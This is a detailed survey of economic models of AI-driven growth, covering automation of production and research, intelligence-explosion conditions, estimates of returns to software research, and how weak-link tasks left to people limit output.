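*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) builds these mechanisms into a simulation of the world economy. In the model, a planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on better chips and software, aiming to give households the best possible consumption over time. The planner also splits the available computing power between training AI, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and running AI workers on those tasks. More AI workers raise output, some of which is invested in more chips. TFP stays constant, so AI speeds up technological progress only in AI itself. As automation spreads, the economy comes to behave like Y = AK.

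The most important input users set is how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do every task. Epoch AI's default is 10^36.5 calculations, adjusted for better software, or about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. The estimate comes from comparisons with brains and evolution, and the plausible range runs from 10^33 to 10^41. Other inputs include the cost of expanding chip production quickly, the share of computing capacity lost each year (30 percent), and the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The default elasticity is about 0.6, so the tasks left to people limit output.

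Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default inputs, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers get less out of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose a task cannot move to another. At 40 percent automation, growth was still 12 percent a year, about the peak that East Asian economies reached in the 20th century.

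There is little reason to trust these numbers. The default run predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when the largest announced project was $500 billion. Adding the research and investor brakes lowers the optimal level only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between optimal and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The implausible growth figure for 2027 makes the second explanation more likely.

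Epoch AI presents the model's outputs as conditional on its assumptions, not as forecasts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* adds that the model has over forty parameters and that the optional brakes can make it especially unstable. The model is better evidence that growth could pick up well before full automation than it is for any particular growth rate or year.

### Robots, mines and land

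GATE ranks tasks only by how much computation they need, so it doesn't distinguish drafting a contract from laying a pipe. The argument for Y = AK requires much more, because machines that multiply without people have to mine ore, refine it, build chip factories, string power lines and repair one another. AI that could do all office work but none of this physical work would leave people as the scarce input.

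Not every job would have to be automated, though. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, some of which people could keep doing without slowing growth. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines unaided while people still help to produce everything that households consume. If capital grew by 11 percent a year and earned a third of the income in consumer industries, consumption would grow by 3.7 percent a year, and workers there would keep their two-thirds share. Their share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is exactly 1. Below 1, consumption growth would be limited by how fast workers became more productive.

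Trammell and Korinek think new kinds of work do not preserve a role for human workers indefinitely. People have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new jobs too. But technology has always created jobs that nobody had imagined, so counting today's tasks understates how far off full automation is.

Growth would depend on the price of robots as well as their skill. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for industrial robots. If every AI worker needed one, their formula would require the economy to save 83 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent a year. With saving at 20 percent, growth would be about 7 percent before subtracting depreciation. This case is pessimistic because much work needs no body, a robot can work at night, and prices would fall as production expanded. Latham-Proença admits to having no credible estimate of A for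 a capital stock that includes robots, power systems, factories and mines.

Robots could replace workers long before they were cheap enough for rapid growth. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, when capital earns a third of income, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can do a worker's job. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, give about $424,000 per worker, so building such a robot would be profitable at any price below roughly $850,000. At that price, an economy that relied on robots for all its labor and invested 20 percent of output could not replace those that wore out. But wages rise as technology improves, so Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to become profitable eventually if it is possible at any cost, whether or not current data show signs of it.

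Land and natural resources would remain scarce even with perfect robots. With a fixed amount of land and no new technology, growth would eventually stop, as in Solow's model. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and land earns 5 percent of income, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives steady growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital earns only a third of income. They think 5 percent is a high estimate of land's share, since natural resources earn less than that today and people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. But today's share is a weak guide to an economy a hundred times larger, and they accept that resources may eventually limit output more.

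Erdil and Besiroglu also make a cruder estimate. Since farming began, growth has sped up about thirtyfold before running into a new limit, slow population growth. If new limits normally appear about that often, there is a 40 percent chance of another one appearing before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. They settle on a lower figure after looking at land, energy and capital individually.

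### Would people keep investing?

Every fast-growth result so far assumes that people reinvest a large part of what they produce. But people who are getting richer every year have less reason to save, so investment might almost stop as output grew rapidly.

In the standard model of saving, the answer depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value, which economists measure with a number η (eta). If η is 2, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much as before. Households then choose a growth rate of

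g = (A − ρ − δ)/η

where ρ (rho) is how much they discount the future each year. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.10 and η = 2. With η at 4, growth would be 9 percent. Getting it down to 3 percent would take an η of 12, which means that doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about four thousand times less to them. Few people behave like that.

The sacrifice would also be short. If households went from consuming 80 percent of output to 44 percent, as Korinek and Suh's investment rate implies, growth of 18 percent would return their consumption to its old level in under four years. Trammell and Korinek show that when A keeps rising, no constant η lets saving fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating. For saving to fall that quickly, people would have to become almost indifferent to further consumption as they got richer.

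Erdil and Besiroglu consider a related worry, that the same number of people would have to find uses for vastly more goods. They reply that the rich already consume many times more than the average person, so raising everyone's consumption to that level would multiply output without any new products.

The standard model treats the whole population as one household, so it does not show who saves. Automation moves income from workers to owners of capital. Owners currently save more, so investment might rise, but it might fall if most capital belongs to retired people who are spending their wealth. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the transition, when part of the money for new machines still comes out of wages. Very fast automation could then shrink wages so much that it cuts off its own funding. This risk ends once the people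 who own machines and AI workers save enough to fund all further automation. In their model, automation can help the economy reach that point even when it lowers total output, because it shifts income to those owners.

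## What happens if AI also does the research?

Machines that did all the work of production would speed up growth, but growth would then settle at a steady rate unless technology kept improving. AI could supply that improvement by doing research, including research on building better AI. Some AI researchers think this feedback could compress years of progress into months, and economists have tried to work out when the rest of the economy would follow.

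### Why self-improvement need not explode

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

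Good left out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Let S be the quality of an AI system that does all the research on itself, and suppose it improves each year by

dS/dt = S^(1 − β)

Here β (beta) is the net effect of two opposite forces. A better system does better research, which lowers β, but the easier improvements have already been made, which raises β. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β). Growth slows as the system gets better if β is positive, stays constant if β is zero, and speeds up if β is negative.

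The table follows four systems that all start at S = 1 and improve at the same pace at first.

| β | S after 1 year | S after 1.9 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.9 | S gains the same amount every year |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | Growth slows towards zero |
| 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | Growth stays constant |
| −0.5 | 4 | 400 | S becomes infinite after 2 years |

In the first three rows, the system goes on improving itself forever without exploding.

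### The first conditions for a growth singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out the first conditions under which AI would cause a singularity in the whole economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace the economics of the subject to the 2017 version of that paper.

In their model, automating all production is the Y = AK case with a rising A, which does not produce a singularity. Automating all research can produce one even if people still make all the goods. Machines then replace researchers in the idea production function, so with K for capital,

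new ideas per year = K × A^φ

More ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines find more ideas. In steady growth K rises in step with A, so the right-hand side behaves like A^(1 + φ). Growth is then constant if φ is zero, accelerates to a singularity if φ is above zero, and slows down if φ is below zero, even though machines do all the research. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that φ is about 0.8 for computer chips but below −2 for the whole economy, so automating research in general would not be enough to keep growth from slowing.

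Aghion and colleagues also showed that a singularity does not require machines to do everything. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, and machines do a share a of production tasks and a share b of research tasks, the condition is

b / ((1 − a) × (1 − φ)) > 1

If machines do half of each, any φ above zero is enough. If φ is −2, they have to do more than three quarters of each. Charles Jones has since said that a step in the published proof is wrong, and Philip Trammell and the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro have each supplied a correct proof. If the elasticity is below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks is never enough, because the tasks left to people eventually limit the total.

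Estimates of φ come from data on human research, and AI might face different limits. One reason research gets harder is that scientists have to learn more before they can add anything. An AI that could absorb far more existing knowledge might avoid that problem. But if the easy discoveries are running out, AI faces the same shortage. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where a better fisherman does not increase the number of fish in the pond.

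### Software, hardware and everything else

A single φ for the whole economy does not capture the difference between chips and other technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, divides research into three sectors. Software research gets more useful work out of the same chip, hardware research gets more calculations for each dollar, and general research improves technology in the rest of the economy.

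Progress in one sector speeds up the others. Better software and hardware increase the amount of work AI can do, and AI can work in all three sectors. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and people spend some of the extra output on more research.

To see how the loops combine, think of the AI workforce as software quality times hardware quality times spending on chips. Suppose this workforce grows by 1 percent.

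- **Software.** If AI does a share fS of software research tasks, research effort rises by fS percent. Software eventually improves by fS/βS percent, where βS is the percentage by which research effort must rise to keep up the same pace after each 1 percent of improvement.
- **Hardware.** With fH and βH defined in the same way, hardware improves by fH/βH percent.
- **General technology.** This improves by fA/βA percent, and output rises by fA/((1 − α)βA) percent. Capital's share of income is α (alpha). Dividing by 1 − α, which is labour's share, allows for the extra machines and buildings that people buy as technology improves.
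- **Production.** If AI does a share fY of the work of producing goods and services, output rises by fY percent, again after people have invested in extra capital.

The extra output pays for more chips in the same proportion, so each of these gains adds to the AI workforce. If they add up to more than the 1 percent that started the process, each round is larger than the last and growth is explosive:

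fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Davidson and colleagues set βS at about 1, βH at 0.2, βA at 3.1 and labour's share at about two thirds. Their hardware figure (βH) matches Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chips, and their general figure (βA) matches the estimate for the whole economy. With these values, hardware research matters far more than anything else.

| Where AI does some of the work | What 10 percent automation adds to the total | Automation needed if AI does nothing elsewhere |
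|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.10 | 100 percent only just reaches 1 |
| Software research | 0.10 | 100 percent only just reaches 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.50 | More than 20 percent |
| General research | 0.05 | Impossible, since 100 percent gives 0.48 |
| Software and hardware research | 0.60 | More than 17 percent |
| All four | 0.75 | More than 13 percent |

The row for production is the Y = AK economy, in which full automation gives constant growth. Software research alone is also on a knife-edge. If AI did all of it, software would keep improving at a constant rate, and a slightly higher βS would make progress fade while a slightly lower one would make it explode. (In terms of Good's argument, the net β is βS − 1, or about zero.)

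The 13 percent threshold is low because it includes AI's work on software and hardware research. Without those, AI would have to do about 67 percent of both production and general research. If AI also did the same share of software research, the threshold would fall to 40 percent, and adding hardware research lowers it to 13 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on βH, which reflects four decades of unusually good progress in chips. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with βH at 1, the threshold would be 29 percent.

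With an elasticity of 1, the automated share equals the share of a sector's spending on work that goes to AI, so a firm also has to do more than use AI in 13 percent of its tasks. A researcher who asks an AI to draft some code has automated very little by this measure if most of the research budget still goes to salaries. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, so nobody outside those companies can say how close they are.

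In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all of software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors. With the model set to match trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years. Their condition for a singularity is that the sectors' contributions total more than 1. Software research contributes 1, and the partial automation elsewhere adds 0.25 from hardware, 0.05 from production and 0.02 from general research, for a total of 1.32.

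The simulation relies on the βs staying the same as technology advances, and it does not predict when AI will be able to do all software research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

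### A race between automation and bottlenecks

If the elasticity is 1, which is a generous assumption, enough AI researchers can make up for slow progress on the tasks that people still do. If it is below 1, those tasks set a ceiling on research, however many AI researchers work on the rest.

Davidson and colleagues extend their model to include such bottlenecks, and find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. As AI takes over more tasks, people can concentrate on the few that are left, which raises the limit those tasks impose. Growth depends on whether that limit rises faster than research gets harder.

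A steady pace of automation gives steady growth. Suppose AI takes over 2 percent of the remaining human research tasks each year, and the elasticity is 0.5. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a fixed number of researchers then becomes 4 percent more effective each year, as if their number were growing at that rate. If φ is 0.5, ideas grow at a steady 8 percent a year. An explosion requires AI to take over the remaining tasks at an increasing pace, which could happen if each advance in AI also made the next tasks easier to automate.

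*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds that feedback into a model of AI research with a fixed number of people and chips. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip produces on those tasks. Economists usually add the two together, which implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

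In his model, capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the company can run enormous numbers of AI researchers on some tasks, but the tasks that still need people slow progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Progress accelerates only if research yields high enough returns in both capability and efficiency.

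Tadepalli estimates a return for each, where a return above 1 means that one round of progress is more than enough to produce the next. He measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, and that slightly less than half of the doublings come from better software rather than more chips. The return on capability comes out at 3.45, but this assumes that research tasks vary in length like the 96 software and research tasks in one test set.

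The return on efficiency is 1.07, so close to 1 that small errors would reverse the result. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

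### How hard is it to improve AI software?

The evidence on software is weak. Researchers usually measure the return to software research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research. Since r is the inverse of βS, the knife-edge is r = 1. Tadepalli collects earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

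| Researchers | Software | Central estimate of r | Range | βS at the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
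| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | None given | 1–4 | 0.25–1 over the range |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The threshold in the six-year simulation is lower, at an r of about 0.68 (a βS of about 1.5), because automation elsewhere makes up the difference. All the central estimates are above this threshold, but three of the ranges extend below it.

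The estimates differ so much partly because nobody can observe software progress directly. Researchers infer it from how much less computing power a new system needs to match an old one. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency that run from 1.5 times for small systems to 10 times for the whole development process. Some of the differences arise because the studies measure different stages of development. If research effort triples each year, which is their rough figure, a yearly gain of 1.5 times gives an r of 0.4, a gain of 3 times gives 1, and a gain of 10 times gives 2.1. Depending on which estimate is right, the same companies could be far below the threshold or far above it.

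Past progress may also be a poor guide because AI companies were buying many more chips while their software improved. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. If bigger AI systems need proportionally bigger experiments, a larger AI workforce would soon run short of chips. Chan and colleagues accept that in that case, on the limited data available, software progress alone could not produce an explosion. But small experiments can sometimes predict what will work at a large scale, and better methods might make them more reliable.

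Chan and colleagues are more confident that AI research can overcome diminishing returns. They cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9, and calculate from them that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation assumes that r stays that high and that nothing else slows progress. They name several things that could, including a shortage of data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take three months or more.

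The paper's signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. This shows that people close to the technology take the idea seriously, but it is not independent support for the economic model, because Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both papers and the estimates of r come from the same small group of studies.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

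Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already accelerate on its own if companies stopped adding people and chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They assume r is about 1 and estimate how much software improvements raise the score. With those values, the feedback sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

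Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, which would put the real figure further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the effect of each point seems to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, in which its Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent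 of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025. Still, progress can speed up for a while without sustaining itself. AI might quickly improve the parts of its own design that are easy to test, then improve more slowly when the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

### How long does each round take?

The models with a singularity treat feedback as continuous, so each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls this delay the generation time. He proves that AI's abilities can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, no matter how large the improvement in each generation.

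Suppose each generation doubles AI's abilities and takes half as long as the one before, starting with two years. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, the acceleration stops at the fourth generation. From then on, abilities increase 16-fold every year but remain finite.

Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up while the generation time fell, continue for a while at a much faster but roughly constant rate, and finally level off near some limit. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because hardly anyone expects a literal singularity. The generation time still matters for hardware research, which does the most to lower the 13 percent threshold. Its feedback loop is slow because new chips usually take years to manufacture and new factories take years to build. The condition shows whether growth would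 eventually speed up, but when that would happen depends heavily on the generation time.

### From better AI to faster growth

Companies may not direct all this research towards the most valuable discoveries. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which usually works but yields small advances, and combining very different ideas, which often fails but can yield large advances. In the model, AI makes it easier to combine very different ideas, but it also helps competitors overtake each new product sooner, so a firm has less time to profit from a breakthrough.

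In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms can become more ambitious at first as AI takes over more research tasks, then retreat to safer work. Knowledge may still grow faster because small advances come more often, but in some simulations its growth rises and then falls. Aghion and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new inventions replace old ones so quickly that nobody can profit from the human part of research, and growth tapers off. Bazzichi and colleagues do not estimate how much automation would make firms turn cautious, so their model is a reason to doubt that growth must keep rising with automation, but not evidence that it will fall. They cite a study which found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many scientific papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5 percent.

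Even an explosion in AI research might have little effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI can quickly test whether a change makes its own training more efficient and learn from the result, but in biology it may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment. Narrow capabilities could therefore accelerate while broad ones improve at their old pace, with breakthroughs in software and mathematics but slow progress in messier work. But the narrow system might discover better ways for AI to learn, in which case broad capabilities would accelerate too.

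Physical work raises the same problem. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that becomes superintelligent at every mental task but no better at physical ones. If production needs both, which they think is hard to dispute, the direct effect on output could be modest. Growth would explode only if the AI could also find ways to improve physical work very quickly, and physical laws may limit those improvements. Power stations, for example, have become only modestly more efficient since the Second World War, while computers have become about 100 billion times faster.

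## How much can the tasks left to people hold growth back?

If AI becomes superb at some tasks while people do the rest at about the same pace as before, how much richer the economy becomes depends on how well a lot of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

### Why plenty of one thing may not help

A shoe factory with a thousand left shoes and ten right shoes can sell ten pairs. Another thousand left shoes would not increase its sales, but one more right shoe would add a pair. Right shoes are the weak link, the essential input that limits how many pairs the factory can sell. The elasticity of substitution between left and right shoes is zero, because no number of one can replace the other.

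Most tasks allow a little more flexibility. With an elasticity of 0.5, two equally important tasks produce

output = 1 / (1/E + 1/H)

where E is the amount of the easy task, which machines can do, and H is the amount of the hard one. If both are 2, output is 1, and however much of the easy task machines do, output cannot pass 2 until someone finds a way to do more of the hard one.

Jones gives the example of a phone company, which has to design the phone, make it, market it, get it into shops and look after customers. Failure at any step can destroy much of the value of the others. Economists sometimes call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones also points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Although a computer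 can invert a matrix almost instantly, an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Weak links also affect prices. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was written. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with other people's, or they would take other jobs, so concerts get more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying slow-improving services, those services take up a growing share of spending, and total growth slows towards their pace.

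For example, suppose the amount of the easy task above grows by 7 percent a year and the amount of the hard one by 1 percent. They start with equal shares of costs, so output at first grows by 4 percent a year. After thirty years, the easy task accounts for only 15 percent of costs and growth is down to 1.9 percent. After fifty years, growth is 1.3 percent, although the amount of the easy task is still growing by 7 percent a year.

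The same scarcity can be good for the people who do the hard tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating even 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise pay because the remaining work becomes more valuable. If AI does every task in a job, as it might for taxi drivers, pay falls.

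### What infinite software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti derived a formula for the most that automating a given set of tasks could add to output. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is constant. Output Y then satisfies

Y^((σ − 1)/σ) = a sum with one term for each group of tasks

and in a competitive economy, each group's share of the sum equals its share of costs, s. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a group with infinite output contributes zero to the sum. That leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Solving for Y gives

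output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a one-time gain of about 2 percent, or about one year of ordinary growth. Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for about a third of GDP if it earns half of all labour income. The table gives the factor by which output would rise.

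| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti round the gain from cognitive work at σ = 0.3 down to 18 percent. At σ = 1, the gain would be infinite in every row because no task would be essential.

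The formula understates what AI could do in two ways. First, the 2 percent covers only what software does now. A program that learned to run a warehouse would automate tasks outside that 2 percent, which have their own share of costs. Second, the formula assumes everyone stays in their current job. Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and capital each account for a third of costs, and σ is 0.3. If the cognitive workers moved to the other workers' tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by 48 percent instead of the 19 percent the formula gives.

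When tasks are weak links, failures reduce output much more than improvements raise it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP became ten times as productive, output would rise by less than 1 percent, but if they became a tenth as productive, output would immediately fall by 68 percent. Jones applies the same reasoning to AI's risks, since someone using AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

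The 68 percent figure follows from an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.3 the fall would be 39 percent, and at 0.5 it would be 8 percent. The right elasticity depends on how long people have to adjust. A failure in Delta Air Lines' system for calculating aircraft weight and balance delayed more than 1,000 flights in November 2026, but crews got by with manual workarounds. With years to adjust, an airline could replace the system.

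### How much growth has come from automation?

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation has contributed to past growth. They treat the economy as a fixed list of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Machines and people both improve at their tasks, and a firm automates a task when using a machine becomes cheaper.

The switch itself adds nothing to productivity if technology improves smoothly. A firm replaces its trench-diggers with an excavator when the two cost the same, so on that day it saves nothing. It gains later because excavators improve faster than diggers do. TFP growth is therefore

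TFP growth = B + (capital's share of income × G)

where G is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. B is the rate at which people improve, plus any other sources of growth, such as better products.

Most of the data come from the official American productivity accounts, which cover private business from 1950 to 2023 and industries such as computers, cars, software and retail from 1987 to 2017. Agriculture has its own series, starting in 1950. These accounts do not record when firms automated each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches and summarises published sources. The tool first listed tasks that each industry has needed throughout the period, such as painting the outside of a car, and then estimated the percentage of each task that machines did in each decade.

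By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. In 2023, workers did only 19 percent of the tasks but earned 58 percent of income. Baumol's argument would suggest this result, because the automated tasks had become cheap.

To estimate B, Jones and Tonetti start with the growth in workers' productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which averaged 2.3 percent a year. Part of this growth came from machines taking over tasks, which left people to concentrate on fewer. In the model, that effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, it is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year, which leaves −0.1 percent for B. G is TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year minus B, divided by capital's 35 percent share of income. That is about 1.3/0.35,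 or 3.6 points a year when calculated from unrounded figures. In the five industries, machines improved between 3.2 and 9.5 points a year faster than people.

The estimate for B implies that people have barely improved at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because the official accounts already exclude the effect of better education, and a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. But nobody has tested the assumption against data on individual tasks, and if it is wrong, the gap between machines and people is smaller.

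Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. The old tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent. Better machines would have added almost nothing to growth, and 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Agriculture would have lost 28 percent of its TFP growth since 1950. For the other industries, where the calculation starts in 1987, the loss ranges from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent in cars. The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved each task at the same rate, though with no new tasks to automate they would probably have worked on something else.

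These results are sensitive to the elasticity and even more sensitive to ChatGPT's dates. The table shows how the results for private business change when Jones and Tonetti vary one or the other.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, percent a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| G, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
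| TFP growth lost without new automation since 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | None given |

At σ = 0.5, a loss above 100 percent means TFP would have fallen. Automation remains the main source of growth in the first three columns. But if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the model no longer implies that machines improved much faster than people, and nearly all of TFP growth could have come from other sources. Jones and Tonetti planned to repeat the exercise many times to measure its consistency. That would catch random errors, but not a mistake ChatGPT made every time.

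### When feedback outweighs the weak links

Jones and Tonetti use the historical estimates to ask whether automation could make growth explode. In their model of the future, people spend part of output on research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and people can spend more on research.

If output rises by 1 percent, research spending rises by 1 percent too. If φ is about −2, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, the stock of ideas ends up a third of a percent larger. Those ideas raise output through better machines, more automation and the extra investment that people can afford. Jones and Tonetti call the total percentage increase in output Φ (capital phi, a different number from φ). As with Davidson and colleagues' condition, growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1.

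When they set the model to match the whole private economy, where machines improved 3.6 points a year faster than people, Φ is 0.95. When they match the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points, Φ is 2.06. Both values assume that people's share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it.

A value of 0.95 might suggest that the economy falls just short of an explosion, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula:

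Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of total output

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, output grows 3 percent a year and σ is 0.3, Φ is about 1. Lowering σ to 0.2 reduces Φ to 0.88, and raising it to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3. If the automation rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, Φ is 0.57. The computer industry's figure is more robust because its automation rate was about 4 percent, which keeps Φ at 1.5 even if σ is almost zero.

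Growth can also become very fast without exploding. Below the threshold, long-run growth in income per person is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person eventually grows by 19 percent a year, although the weak links make the economy approach that rate very slowly. If the population grows by only 0.5 percent a year, the long-run rate is 9.5 percent, and if the population is constant, it is zero. Long-run growth therefore depends as much on the population assumption as on the technology, and birth rates are falling.

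### Can AI change how easily tasks replace one another?

Most of the evidence for a low σ comes from studies of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that puts it at 0.3 on average, and newer studies that estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. In these studies, firms can respond to higher wages by using machines for more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper limit on σ.

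They also found that the share of private business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing power kept growing. An elasticity below 1 would produce such a fall. The earlier rise fits the model if firms at the time were giving computers new tasks faster than computing was getting cheaper.

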